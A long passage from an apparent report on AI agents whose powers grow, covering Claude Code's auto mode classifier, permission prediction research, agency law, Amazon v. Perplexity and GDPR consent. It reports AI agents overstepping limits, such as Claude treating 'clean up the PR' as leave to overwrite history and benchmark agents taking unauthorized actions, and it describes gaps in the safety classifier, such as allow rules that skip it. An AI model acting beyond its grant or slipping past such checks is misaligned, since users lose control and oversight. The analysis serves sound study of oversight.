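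The classifier treats consent given in conversation just as narrowly. To override a block on a dangerous action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers only that action. This is close to O'Neill's view that people consent to an action under a description. A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost if the software condenses a long session and drops that message. To set a firm limit, the user needs a standing rule that denies the action.

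When the classifier blocks something, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts, and it resumes auto mode once the user approves the action. If nobody is there to answer, the action doesn't run. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the user loses some chances to correct it besides permission prompts.

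The classifier examines individual actions, so it could catch a drafting tool the first time the tool tried to send a letter to a stranger. But a user's rule to allow a particular tool normally takes effect before the classifier runs. If an update then gave that tool new powers under the same name, the classifier wouldn't review its new actions.

The actions that auto mode blocks have changed. In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing to a project's main branch, the shared version of its code, among the actions blocked by default. The current documentation lists pushing to that branch among the actions auto mode allows, subject to checks on the content. Someone who chose auto mode that spring may therefore now have an agent that can do something the classifier used to block, even though she hasn't changed her setting.

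### How much it blocks

Anthropic tested the classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 paid testers. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89 percent), while the testers refused 143 (13.6 percent). The classifier did no worse in long sessions. It blocked all but six of the commands the testers had refused, so on this test even the attentive testers would have given up little protection by relying on it.

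Those commands were clearly dangerous, but an agent's real mistakes are often less obvious. Anthropic's engineers collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the March version of the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had identified the danger but made the error about consent described earlier. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The engineers tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

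The classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Its first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of them. A stricter version would miss fewer harmful actions but interrupt users more often.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This suggests that auto mode's advantage extends beyond the experiment, but the evidence is weaker because people chose their own modes, a model graded the harm, and the figures don't show how often either kind of session was flagged.

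Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode, and its engineers call the mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

### The change of default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, developers had to switch it on, and the company recommended using it in isolated environments. By July, it was available to all Claude Code users. In August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the change that day and noted that it didn't apply if a user or administrator had pinned another setting.

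The change affected who approves Claude's use of its tools, not which tools it has. A developer who had left Claude Code in Manual mode had to approve most shell commands one at a time, so she had not given it general permission to run them. Under the new default, Claude Code can run any command that the classifier lets through.

Auto mode reduced the agent's powers for some users. It sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python code, because they would let commands bypass the classifier. A user with such a rule gained a check, and few people would insist on being asked about that. The difficult case is the user who had no such rule and relied on the prompts.

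Anthropic gave notice, so the expansion wasn't silent in the ordinary sense. In a terminal, the one-time notice appears at the top of the session. In VS Code, it's a card that stays until the user dismisses it. The status bar shows the current mode, which the user can change with a keyboard shortcut. For people who had set a different default, Claude Code went further and asked once whether they wanted to switch.

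A developer who read the message, saw the status bar and carried on has probably accepted the new arrangement, since she knew what she was accepting and could easily have gone back. But Anthropic's case for the change rests on evidence that people don't read what Claude Code shows them, so it can't assume that they read a message at the top of a session. If a developer missed the message, the fact that she carried on isn't evidence that she agreed.

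Writing as a user, Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, makes the same distinction between choosing a mode and getting it by default. Vonk had switched to auto mode in June, knowing what it did, and accepted that if it went wrong "that was on me". Vonk points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

Notice was therefore enough for some users and not for others, and Anthropic couldn't easily tell them apart. It could have asked everyone who should approve commands, since it had already written that question for people with a different default. Some would have clicked through without reading, but one question about who approves commands is much easier to take in than the hundredth question about a command. Auto mode was optional for business customers at first, to give administrators time to review the change, though it has since become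 the default on every plan. Individual users, who have no administrator, arguably needed that time more.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Many people who use those apps aren't programmers. A month earlier, Anthropic had merged its chat product with its agent for everyday work, and its announcement, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, promised users, "You keep the final say." Users can still change the mode or stop a task. But someone who connected Gmail when Claude asked before sending every email may now have an assistant that sends emails without asking if they pass the automated check. Anthropic notes that the data it published in August is specifically about Claude Code.

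### Predicting what a user would allow

A reviewing model could try to learn what each user wants instead of applying the same defaults to everyone. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software can predict people's decisions about sharing their data. Its 205 participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided what data it could share in situations such as booking a flight or filing taxes. They could answer yes or no, either permanently or just once.

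The researchers then combined two methods. A language model read a person's earlier decisions and details such as age and attitudes to privacy, and a second program looked for people with similar answers. Together they predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. When the researchers kept only the system's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but these covered just 25.9 percent of requests.

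The overall figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 69 percent of the decisions were permissions, and software that always answered yes would have been right that often. Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, the system was right slightly less often, 66.9 percent of the time, but it recognized most refusals, all of which the always-yes software would have missed.

The system made both kinds of error at about the same rate. It predicted permission in 15.2 percent of the cases where people had refused, and refusal in 14.8 percent of those where they had agreed. Wrongly predicting permission is usually worse, because a shared detail may be impossible to recover, while the user can still be asked about a withheld one. With payment details, the system was right only 59.1 percent of the time, mostly because it was too cautious. It was also less accurate for people whose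 choices varied. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right 49 percent of the time.

That participant's case points to a risk with agents whose powers grow. From a hundred drafts that Ana approved, a system can learn how she feels about drafts. If it applies the same pattern to sending, it may predict with high confidence that she would approve, and be wrong.

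Wu and colleagues also tested the system only on permanent answers, "always" and "never". On average, participants had given one-time answers to more than half of the requests. Like the people who wrote "ask" in Yan's experiment, they had left future decisions open, and the accuracy figures don't measure how well software could make those decisions for them. Even a system that predicted people's answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed certain data, they shared it 78 percent of the time.

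Wu and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. They want the software to ask users when it is uncertain and to let users revoke its decisions.

### Better protection and missing permission

The argument for replacing prompts is that a model can serve their purpose better. Suppose Ana's assistant asks before sending emails so that she can stop any she doesn't want sent. If a model stops more of those emails than she does, and doesn't get tired, then keeping the prompt out of respect for her choices would leave her less safe and preserve only a click she barely notices making. Anthropic's figures strongly support this argument, at least for clearly dangerous actions.

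But a prompt also lets Ana give or refuse permission. Suppose a colleague correctly predicts that Ana would sign a petition, and signs her name to it. She may agree with every word and still object because the colleague used her name without asking. A better prediction would make the petition less likely to embarrass her, but she still wouldn't have signed it. Similarly, most participants in the Seattle research valued being asked even though they agreed.

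Both the mental and the evidential accounts of consent discussed earlier support this reply, because they make permission depend on something Ana has actually intended or done, not on what she would have said if asked. A prediction of what she would have said is evidence of her preferences, but it isn't evidence that she gave permission.

Still, people don't have to give permission one action at a time. Ana can decide to let a model review her assistant's emails, much as a manager can let a deputy sign routine letters. Her permission comes from that decision, and the model only has to work out which emails it covers. So if Vonk's agent and the agent of someone who never noticed the new default run the same command, and the same classifier passes both, only Vonk has clearly authorized it. If the model lets through something outside what Ana delegated, her decision to use a reviewer doesn't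 authorize it. The engineers' 52 cases show that judging whether an action falls within what the user authorized was also the hardest task for the classifier.

A company can usually add a check that blocks dangerous actions without asking the user, just as a narrower policy needs no approval, but approving actions for her needs a different justification because it takes over a decision that was hers. Anthropic could have run the classifier in Manual mode as well, so that it blocked dangerous commands before users could approve them. That would have given users most of the protection reflected in the 89 percent figure while leaving their approvals in place. The figure therefore strongly supports adding the classifier, but it is a much weaker argument for removing the prompts.

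Removing the prompts mainly adds convenience. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25 percent more sets of code changes, though these users may have been more productive to begin with. Many people would gladly accept fewer interruptions on those terms. That is a good reason to offer them the choice, and for an assistant like Ana's to keep asking before each email until she has chosen.

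## What agency law says about an agent whose powers have grown

A manager who lets a deputy sign routine letters may later be bound by one she never meant to allow. Courts have dealt with such disputes for centuries, and the rules they developed make up agency law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out these rules for the United States. American courts often follow it, although it isn't a statute. Under its definition, agency arises when two people, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to her control.

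Suppose Ana (the principal) employs a secretary, Ben (her agent), to draft letters for her to sign. Later, the office manager gives every secretary a stamp of their employer's signature. Ben can now send letters in Ana's name, without anyone having asked for her consent. Although Ben is a person, his position is much the same as that of Ana's AI assistant after the update.

### Who stands in the software's place

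Software can't be an agent in the legal sense because agency requires two persons who agree. The Restatement's commentary on section 1.04 treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Some statutes nonetheless call such programs "electronic agents". Kleinberger (2011) cites the term in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* as an example of the law's careless use of agency concepts.

Someone else therefore has to answer for what the software does, and one candidate is the user. If the assistant is Ana's tool, an email it sends is her email, just as if she had typed it. This rule is simple but hard on her, because an update she never heard of has made her the sender of whatever the assistant sends. It also leaves no room to ask what she authorized, because people don't give authority to tools.

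The company that provides the assistant could also be the agent. It has arguably agreed to act for Ana on her instructions, which would make the company her agent and the software its instrument. Under section 1.02, the parties' own label doesn't settle the matter, though the company may deny in its terms that it is her agent. A better objection is that a principal has to be in control, and Ana has no control over updates.

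The deployer, the business that puts an AI agent in front of its customers, is usually the easiest party to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to pay.

When an assistant's powers grow, agency rules fit the provider best, because the provider made the change and can look up the user's settings. A court could apply these rules directly if it found that the provider was an agent, or borrow them by analogy.

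### Why a new ability brings no new actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way. His belief must also accord with her manifestations, meaning what she has said or done.

Ben's sincere belief that Ana would like a letter to go out today isn't enough to authorize him to send it. The stamp came from the office manager, so it isn't evidence of what Ana wants. Likewise, the company added the new address field to Ana's drafting tool, and it can't treat its own update as evidence of her wishes. Ana has said and done nothing new, so the assistant has no authority to use its new ability to send.

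This test closely resembles Dougherty's evidential account of consent, which also depends on what the evidence supports at the time of the action. Software may not have beliefs in the sense the test requires, so a court would have to ask what the company could reasonably believe. The company's records would show that when Ana let the tool run without asking her, it could only save drafts.

Actual authority also covers some acts the principal never mentions. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, quotes section 2.02, which extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Its example is a customer who asks a mechanic to repair her brakes. Her request covers each turn of the wrench, but not opening a laboratory for new braking technology.

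Incidental authority can have consequences the principal doesn't expect. In *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), homeowners hired roofers to buy and install shingles whose wrappers carried the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration clause. According to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement of Agency*, the court held that accepting those terms was incidental to buying the shingles, so the homeowners had to arbitrate. A user who tells an AI agent to buy shoes has probably also authorized it to accept the shop's ordinary terms, even though she will never see them.

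Looking up how to spell a correspondent's name is incidental to drafting a reply, but sending the reply is not, because Ana can use an unsent draft. A broader instruction, such as "deal with my routine mail", would cover sending as soon as the assistant had a tool for it. Ana could still narrow that instruction, because section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within his actual authority and follow all lawful instructions.

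### When a change ends authority

An agent's authority can also end without any word from the principal. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, this happens when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree to what the agent is doing. The agent then needs the principal's consent again to continue.

Under this rule, Ana's assistant has no authority to send, and the update may also have ended the drafting tool's exemption from approval. She exempted the tool because a draft couldn't leave her mailbox. Once that stopped being true, the company had reason to conclude that she no longer wanted the tool to run unsupervised. The company could avoid the problem by keeping the old drafting tool and offering sending separately.

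The rule is less helpful when the provider replaces the model. Most users would accept a slightly worse one, so the provider couldn't reasonably conclude that they had all withdrawn their agreement. But if the provider's own tests showed that the new model followed hidden instructions in emails far more often, the provider would find it harder to assume that people still wanted the agent reading their medical correspondence.

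An agent's authority also ends when the agent dies or, if it is an organization, ceases to exist. If the model were the recipient of Ana's grant, the grant would end each time the company retired a model. This is another reason to treat the company as the recipient.

Ana can revoke the authority herself at any time. Under section 3.10, a principal can do so even if she agreed not to, with a few exceptions such as powers given as security for a debt. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. If Ana types "stop answering my landlord" into the chat, the company should count as having notice, because it gave her the chat as the place for instructions. It would still have notice if the software later lost the message, just as a secretary who forgot an instruction would still have received it.

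### What the agent has to tell the principal

Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows or should know the principal would want, or that matter to his duties. Ben would have to tell Ana about the stamp. If the company were her agent, it would have to tell her that the drafting tool can now send mail to anyone, and a line about "improved email handling" wouldn't be enough. But telling her wouldn't give the assistant authority to send mail, because authority still has to come from something she says or does.

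The rules are stricter when the agent wants permission to act against the principal's interests. Unless the principal consents, the Restatement forbids an agent to take benefits from third parties in connection with his work or to use her confidential information for his own purposes. An AI assistant's provider might want to do both, by taking commissions from shops and learning from users' mail. Under section 8.06, the principal's consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly with her and discloses all the material facts, though he needn't disclose facts she has shown that she already knows or doesn't wish to know. Her consent must also cover either a specific act or acts of a specified type that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

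A clause accepting "any features we add later" would fail this test if a later feature let the provider profit at the user's expense. The US rules on broad consent in medical research set a similar test.

### When outsiders can rely on the agent

Ana may have to honour an email that she never authorized. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes this from actual authority, which depends on the agent's reasonable belief.

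Suppose Ana once told her landlord that her AI assistant handles her correspondence. After the update, the assistant emails him to accept a new lease at an extra 150 euros a month. He can't see her settings and is relying on what she told him, so a court might well hold her to the lease. She would then have to recover her loss from the company, if the company was her agent, because it had exceeded its actual authority. The rule protects outsiders who had no way of knowing that an agent had exceeded its authority.

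The outsider's belief has to come from something Ana did. Apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent", according to *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. So it isn't enough for the assistant to say in an email that it is authorized to sign for Ana, or for the company to advertise that the assistant can. The belief must also be reasonable. If the assistant agreed to pay double the rent, the landlord ought to check with Ana.

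If the email comes from Ana's own address and doesn't mention an assistant, the landlord will think she wrote it. Apparent authority fits badly here because he has no belief about an agent's authority. Section 2.05 of the Restatement fits better. Under it, Ana is liable if the landlord justifiably relied on the transaction to his detriment, believing it was made on her account, and she either caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. Ana was hardly careless, since she had never heard of the assistant's new power. But once she finds the email in her sent folder, she should promptly write to the landlord to correct his belief.

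Switching off the assistant won't fully protect her either. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can continue after actual authority has ended, for as long as outsiders reasonably believe the assistant still has actual authority. She has to tell people who were used to dealing with the assistant that it no longer acts for her.

### Approving an action afterwards

A principal can also accept an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. The act then has the same effect as if she had authorized it beforehand. She can ratify it by saying so or by behaving in a way that justifies assuming she agrees. If the assistant confirms a dentist appointment without authority, and Ana reads the email and turns up for the appointment, she has ratified the confirmation.

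Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, ratification doesn't bind a principal who didn't know the material facts and didn't realize she was missing them. Suppose the assistant reports that it "handled 12 emails" and Ana taps a thumbs-up. If one of those emails sent her doctor's letter to a stranger, she hasn't ratified that disclosure, because nothing in the report suggested it. A user who approves the details knowing she hasn't read them may be bound.

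Ratification is also all or nothing for a single transaction. If an agent signs a user up for a discount that comes with a yearly subscription, she can't keep the discount and reject the subscription.

Ratifying one email doesn't authorize the next. But if Ana reads and approves such emails every week, the company could eventually have reason to believe she wants the assistant to send them. That belief would be less reasonable if the company's data showed that she approves everything within two seconds.

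### Dangerous powers in a power of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorizes someone to act for her, often in case she becomes ill. Most US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model statute. The Act offers a useful way to limit a very general grant of authority.

Under section 201 of the Act, a document can give the agent authority to do everything the principal could do. Even then, the agent needs the document's express permission for certain acts, such as making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who will receive an account or insurance payment when the principal dies, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else. The Act's standard form lists such powers separately, with a warning that they could significantly reduce the principal's property, and she must initial each one she wants to grant.

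The Act is more permissive about other kinds of growth. An agent's authority extends to property that the principal acquires later, so the principal needn't sign a new document whenever she opens a bank account. The agent may therefore deal with more property over time, but general wording still doesn't give the agent the listed powers.

A similar rule for AI agents might require an express grant before an agent could send messages, spend money, delete data, pass information to another company or hand work to another agent. The instruction "Help me with my email" would then cover later improvements in the agent's search and drafting, but it would never allow the agent to send messages. The user wouldn't have to think of the dangerous powers herself, which many people fail to do when they write rules for software.

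The comparison is imperfect because people sign few powers of attorney, often with a lawyer or notary present, whereas a company could put all the boxes on one setup screen and invite the user to tick them at once. An express grant would mean more if the company had to ask for each power when the user first needed it.

### Electronic agents and unexpected actions

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. People therefore can't escape a contract merely because software made it, but the section doesn't settle which purchases the user had authorized.

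Section 10 of the Act lets a person undo a transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must act promptly and return what she received. This rule would help a customer who types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website, but it wouldn't help Ana, because her own software made the mistake.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with unexpected actions more directly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It applies only where a state enacts it. It covers systems that can act without a person reviewing each action, including ones whose behaviour isn't fully predetermined.

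Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding to whom the system's actions are attributed. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. If this applied to the lease, the landlord would point out that Ana uses the assistant for her correspondence. She could answer that she used it to draft letters and never for the purpose of making contracts. The wording allows that argument, though a court might well read "that purpose" more broadly.

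Article 8, which states may leave out, offers her a second defence. The landlord couldn't rely on the acceptance if two conditions held:

- Ana could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The landlord knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she didn't expect it.

Ana easily meets the first condition, because the tool couldn't send anything when she set it up and nobody told her it had changed. The second is much harder to meet, because the landlord would see nothing wrong with an ordinary rent increase. Article 8 therefore protects users less well when an unauthorized contract looks ordinary than when its terms are strange. The Model Law leaves any other legal consequences to national law, so attributing the email to Ana wouldn't prevent her from making a claim against the provider.

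European lawyers are working on more detailed rules. The European Law Institute adopted model rules for consumers' AI assistants in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). For businesses, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner have drafted contract terms that build on the UN text, though the institute hasn't approved them (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

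### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that stays within its user's authority may still lack the permission of the website where it acts. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

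Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and demanded that Perplexity's agents act openly. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

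On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring the AI agents in Perplexity's Comet browser from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

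An earlier case about Facebook supported this distinction. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that Facebook could shut out the company Power Ventures even though users had willingly given the company their passwords. On this reasoning, Ana can give an agent her own permission but not the platform's.

The order never took full effect. The appeals court paused it within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and a three-judge panel set it aside on 4 August.

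The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on a different point. The anti-hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the judges concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, because its servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The Assistant couldn't be the one accessing them either, because it is "a tool, not a person". That left the user as the one accessing Amazon's site, with the Assistant's help. The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

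They therefore didn't decide whether a user's permission can replace the platform's. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents. But *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) warns against reading too much into the reversal, because it depended on how Comet works. A court might rule differently on an assistant that logs in to a shop from its provider's own servers.

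Who counts as entering Amazon's site could also change as an agent's powers grow. If a user tells the Assistant to find her a kettle, it makes sense to say that she enters the site. But suppose an update lets the Assistant reorder household goods whenever it predicts she is running low. If she never asked for that, it is much less natural to call the visit hers. The judges expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to gain entry itself.

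Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. It argued that website owners are entitled to set terms for AI agents and are best placed to guard against the agents' mistakes, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Amazon then turned to contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), it filed an amended complaint on 21 September that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The day before, it had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that its access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store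 customers' login details. Meta says the agent can't see their passwords.

The August ruling may be worse for users than it looks. If the user is the one who enters the site, she may also be the one who breaks its terms, even if she only kept using an assistant that had gained the ability to shop. Ana's Gmail connection avoids this problem because Google grants its own permission through the same sign-in page where she gives hers.

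### Whose permission should count

An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest argues that courts should presume an agent to be authorized when it acts at a user's direction. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue for a more conditional rule in *Delegation Rights*. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have software use privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke this authority, and it can't extend beyond what she could do by hand.

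Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare rules for when platforms may exclude AI agents. If platforms can exclude any agent, users and developers have less reason to invest in useful automation, because the platform can cut them off afterwards. If users can admit any agent, its developer has too little reason to invest in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose requiring platforms to admit agents certified as safe, accountable and explicitly authorized by the user, and letting them refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the argument but don't estimate the size of these effects in any real dispute. Certification would also have to account for growth in an agent's powers, since an update could turn a certified agent into one that nobody has examined.

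### Whether AI companies should owe an agent's duties

Some scholars would give technology companies duties like those of a human agent. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2016) argues that companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He compares these companies to doctors and lawyers, because people depend on them, can't easily check what they do and have to trust them with private information. An AI assistant fits this description better than most websites do, since it acts in the user's name.

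Software may have no intentions for a court to examine. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would therefore apply objective standards of behaviour to the people and companies responsible for AI systems. Agency law already uses a partly objective standard, because actual authority depends on what an agent could reasonably believe.

Critics doubt that a company can be loyal to its users. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, point out that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, whose interests can conflict with the users'. If a company makes its money from advertising or personal data, a promise of loyalty to users would either contradict its business model or mean very little.

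Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for identifying problems with AI agents, including hidden information, wide discretion and divided loyalty, but doubts that its usual remedies will work. An employer can offer an employee a bonus, review his work or dismiss him. These methods may fail with software that makes uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale nobody can supervise.

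Kolt's doubts are a strong reason not to treat the model itself as the agent, but a weaker reason to excuse the provider, which does respond to money and lawsuits. Khan and Pozen's objection is harder to answer, but it concerns loyalty more than authority. To stay within its actual authority, a company only has to leave the new sending function off until Ana asks for it. It can do that for a million users at once, without putting her interests ahead of its shareholders'.

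## What data protection and consumer law require when a service changes

Agency law mostly determines who is responsible for an email that Ana's assistant sends without authority. Data protection and consumer law apply earlier, when the company changes the service, and they bind the company whether or not it counts as her agent. If Ana lives in the European Union, the update falls under both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and a 2019 EU directive on digital services. American law relies more on holding companies to their promises.

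### What counts as consent under the GDPR

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), a company may process personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, such as consent. Ana doesn't need a ground for using the assistant on her own mail, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption is for individuals, so the company can't use it.

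The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains the conditions for consent in *Guidelines 05/2020* (2020). The guidelines aren't law, but they show how regulators read it. They are still current, since the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026) summarizes them for companies. Consent must be:

- Freely given. A photo-editing app can't refuse to edit photos for people who decline location tracking, because editing doesn't need it. By the same reasoning, the company shouldn't take away Ana's drafts because she declines sending.
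- Specific. The company has to ask separately about each purpose, and "improving user experience" is too vague to be one.
- Informed. Ana has to know who is asking, what data they will use and why, and that she can change her mind.
- Unambiguous. She has to do something that clearly signals agreement. Silence, a pre-ticked box and continued use of the service don't count.

A company that relies on consent therefore can't get it from a line in the release notes or from a clause in its terms accepting "any features we add later". Such a clause names no purpose, and the EDPB doesn't accept agreement to general terms as consent to the use of data. The company also has to prove that Ana consented, so it needs to keep a record of what the screen showed her as well as her click.

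Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In an EDPB example, a music festival breaks this rule by letting customers agree to marketing with one click but making them phone a call centre on weekdays to stop it. If Ana can let the assistant send emails with one tap in the app, she must be able to stop it there just as easily, without paying or getting a worse service. Emails the assistant lawfully sent before she withdrew consent remain lawful.

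The EDPB also recognizes consent fatigue, which it calls "click fatigue", and says the GDPR obliges companies to find ways to deal with it. Its example is letting people express their choices through their browser settings, provided that the settings treat each purpose separately and name the companies involved. As an example of how to make requests clear, the guidelines describe a company that tests new wording on panels of customers until they understand it. A request may interrupt people if a less disruptive one would leave their answer unclear.

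In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed that if someone refuses a request for consent, the company should have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The proposal was aimed mainly at cookie banners, but a similar rule would suit AI agents. The company could still ask Ana to approve a new power, but if she refused, it couldn't wear her down by asking again every week.

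### When the processing changes

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The EDPB describes the principle as a safeguard against "function creep", where purposes gradually widen after people have handed over their data.

Under the guidelines, a company needs new consent if it changes its purposes or adds a new one. It also needs new consent if its processing operations "change or evolve considerably", because the original consent is then no longer valid.

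The company has some room to dispute the first trigger. The EDPB accepts that one consent can cover different operations that serve the same purpose, so the company could argue that drafting and sending both serve the purpose of handling Ana's email. That argument works only if the company described the purpose that broadly on the first day and a regulator accepts "handling your email" as specific. If the screen read "to write drafts for you to review", sending is a new purpose.

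The second trigger is harder to avoid. The GDPR's definition of processing lists "disclosure by transmission" separately from using and storing data. Before the update, the tool used Ana's letters to write drafts that only she could see. Now it can disclose them to anyone with an email address. The EDPB doesn't define "considerably". A better spelling checker clearly wouldn't qualify, but it is hard to see how the new ability to disclose Ana's letters could fail to.

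Replacing the model usually wouldn't require new consent either, since the purpose and the operations stay the same. This holds even if the new model comes from another supplier, as long as the supplier only processes data on the company's behalf. The company must disclose such suppliers in its privacy information but needn't name them when it asks for consent. If another company wants to use Ana's mail for its own purposes, however, it can rely on the consent she has already given only if the original request named it.

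The GDPR sets no fixed expiry date for consent. How long consent lasts depends on its scope, the context and what the person expects. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommends refreshing it at suitable intervals as good practice, but this isn't a duty, so Ana's old permission for filing holiday receipts wouldn't automatically lapse.

Valid consent doesn't give an agent unlimited access to data, because the GDPR separately limits companies to the data they need for their purpose. Overreaching agents seem more likely to break this rule than any other. In the benchmark of tempting shortcuts described earlier, Cao and colleagues matched the agents' unauthorized actions to laws in the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong, and this GDPR rule was the most frequent match for every model. A language model did the matching, which doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, but the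 result suggests that regulators should look at what an agent reads as well as what it sends.

### When the company relies on a contract

Many providers won't rely on consent for an assistant's basic work, because the GDPR also allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the user. For example, an assistant has to read a user's mail to draft replies to it. A company relying on this ground doesn't need separate consent to use the user's data. The user therefore has no consent to withdraw, but can stop using the service.

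A company can rely on Article 6(1)(b) only for data uses that are "necessary" for the contract. According to Mondaq's *EDPB guidelines on processing personal data under GDPR Article 6(1)(b)*, mentioning a use in the contract doesn't make it necessary. The use has to be objectively needed for something integral to the service, and it isn't if the company has a realistic, less intrusive alternative. Sending isn't needed for a drafting service, which had already worked for two months without it.

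But if Ana tells the assistant to send a particular reply, sending it is plainly necessary to do what she asked. The contract ground therefore suits a new feature that waits for the user's instruction much better than one that acts on an old setting.

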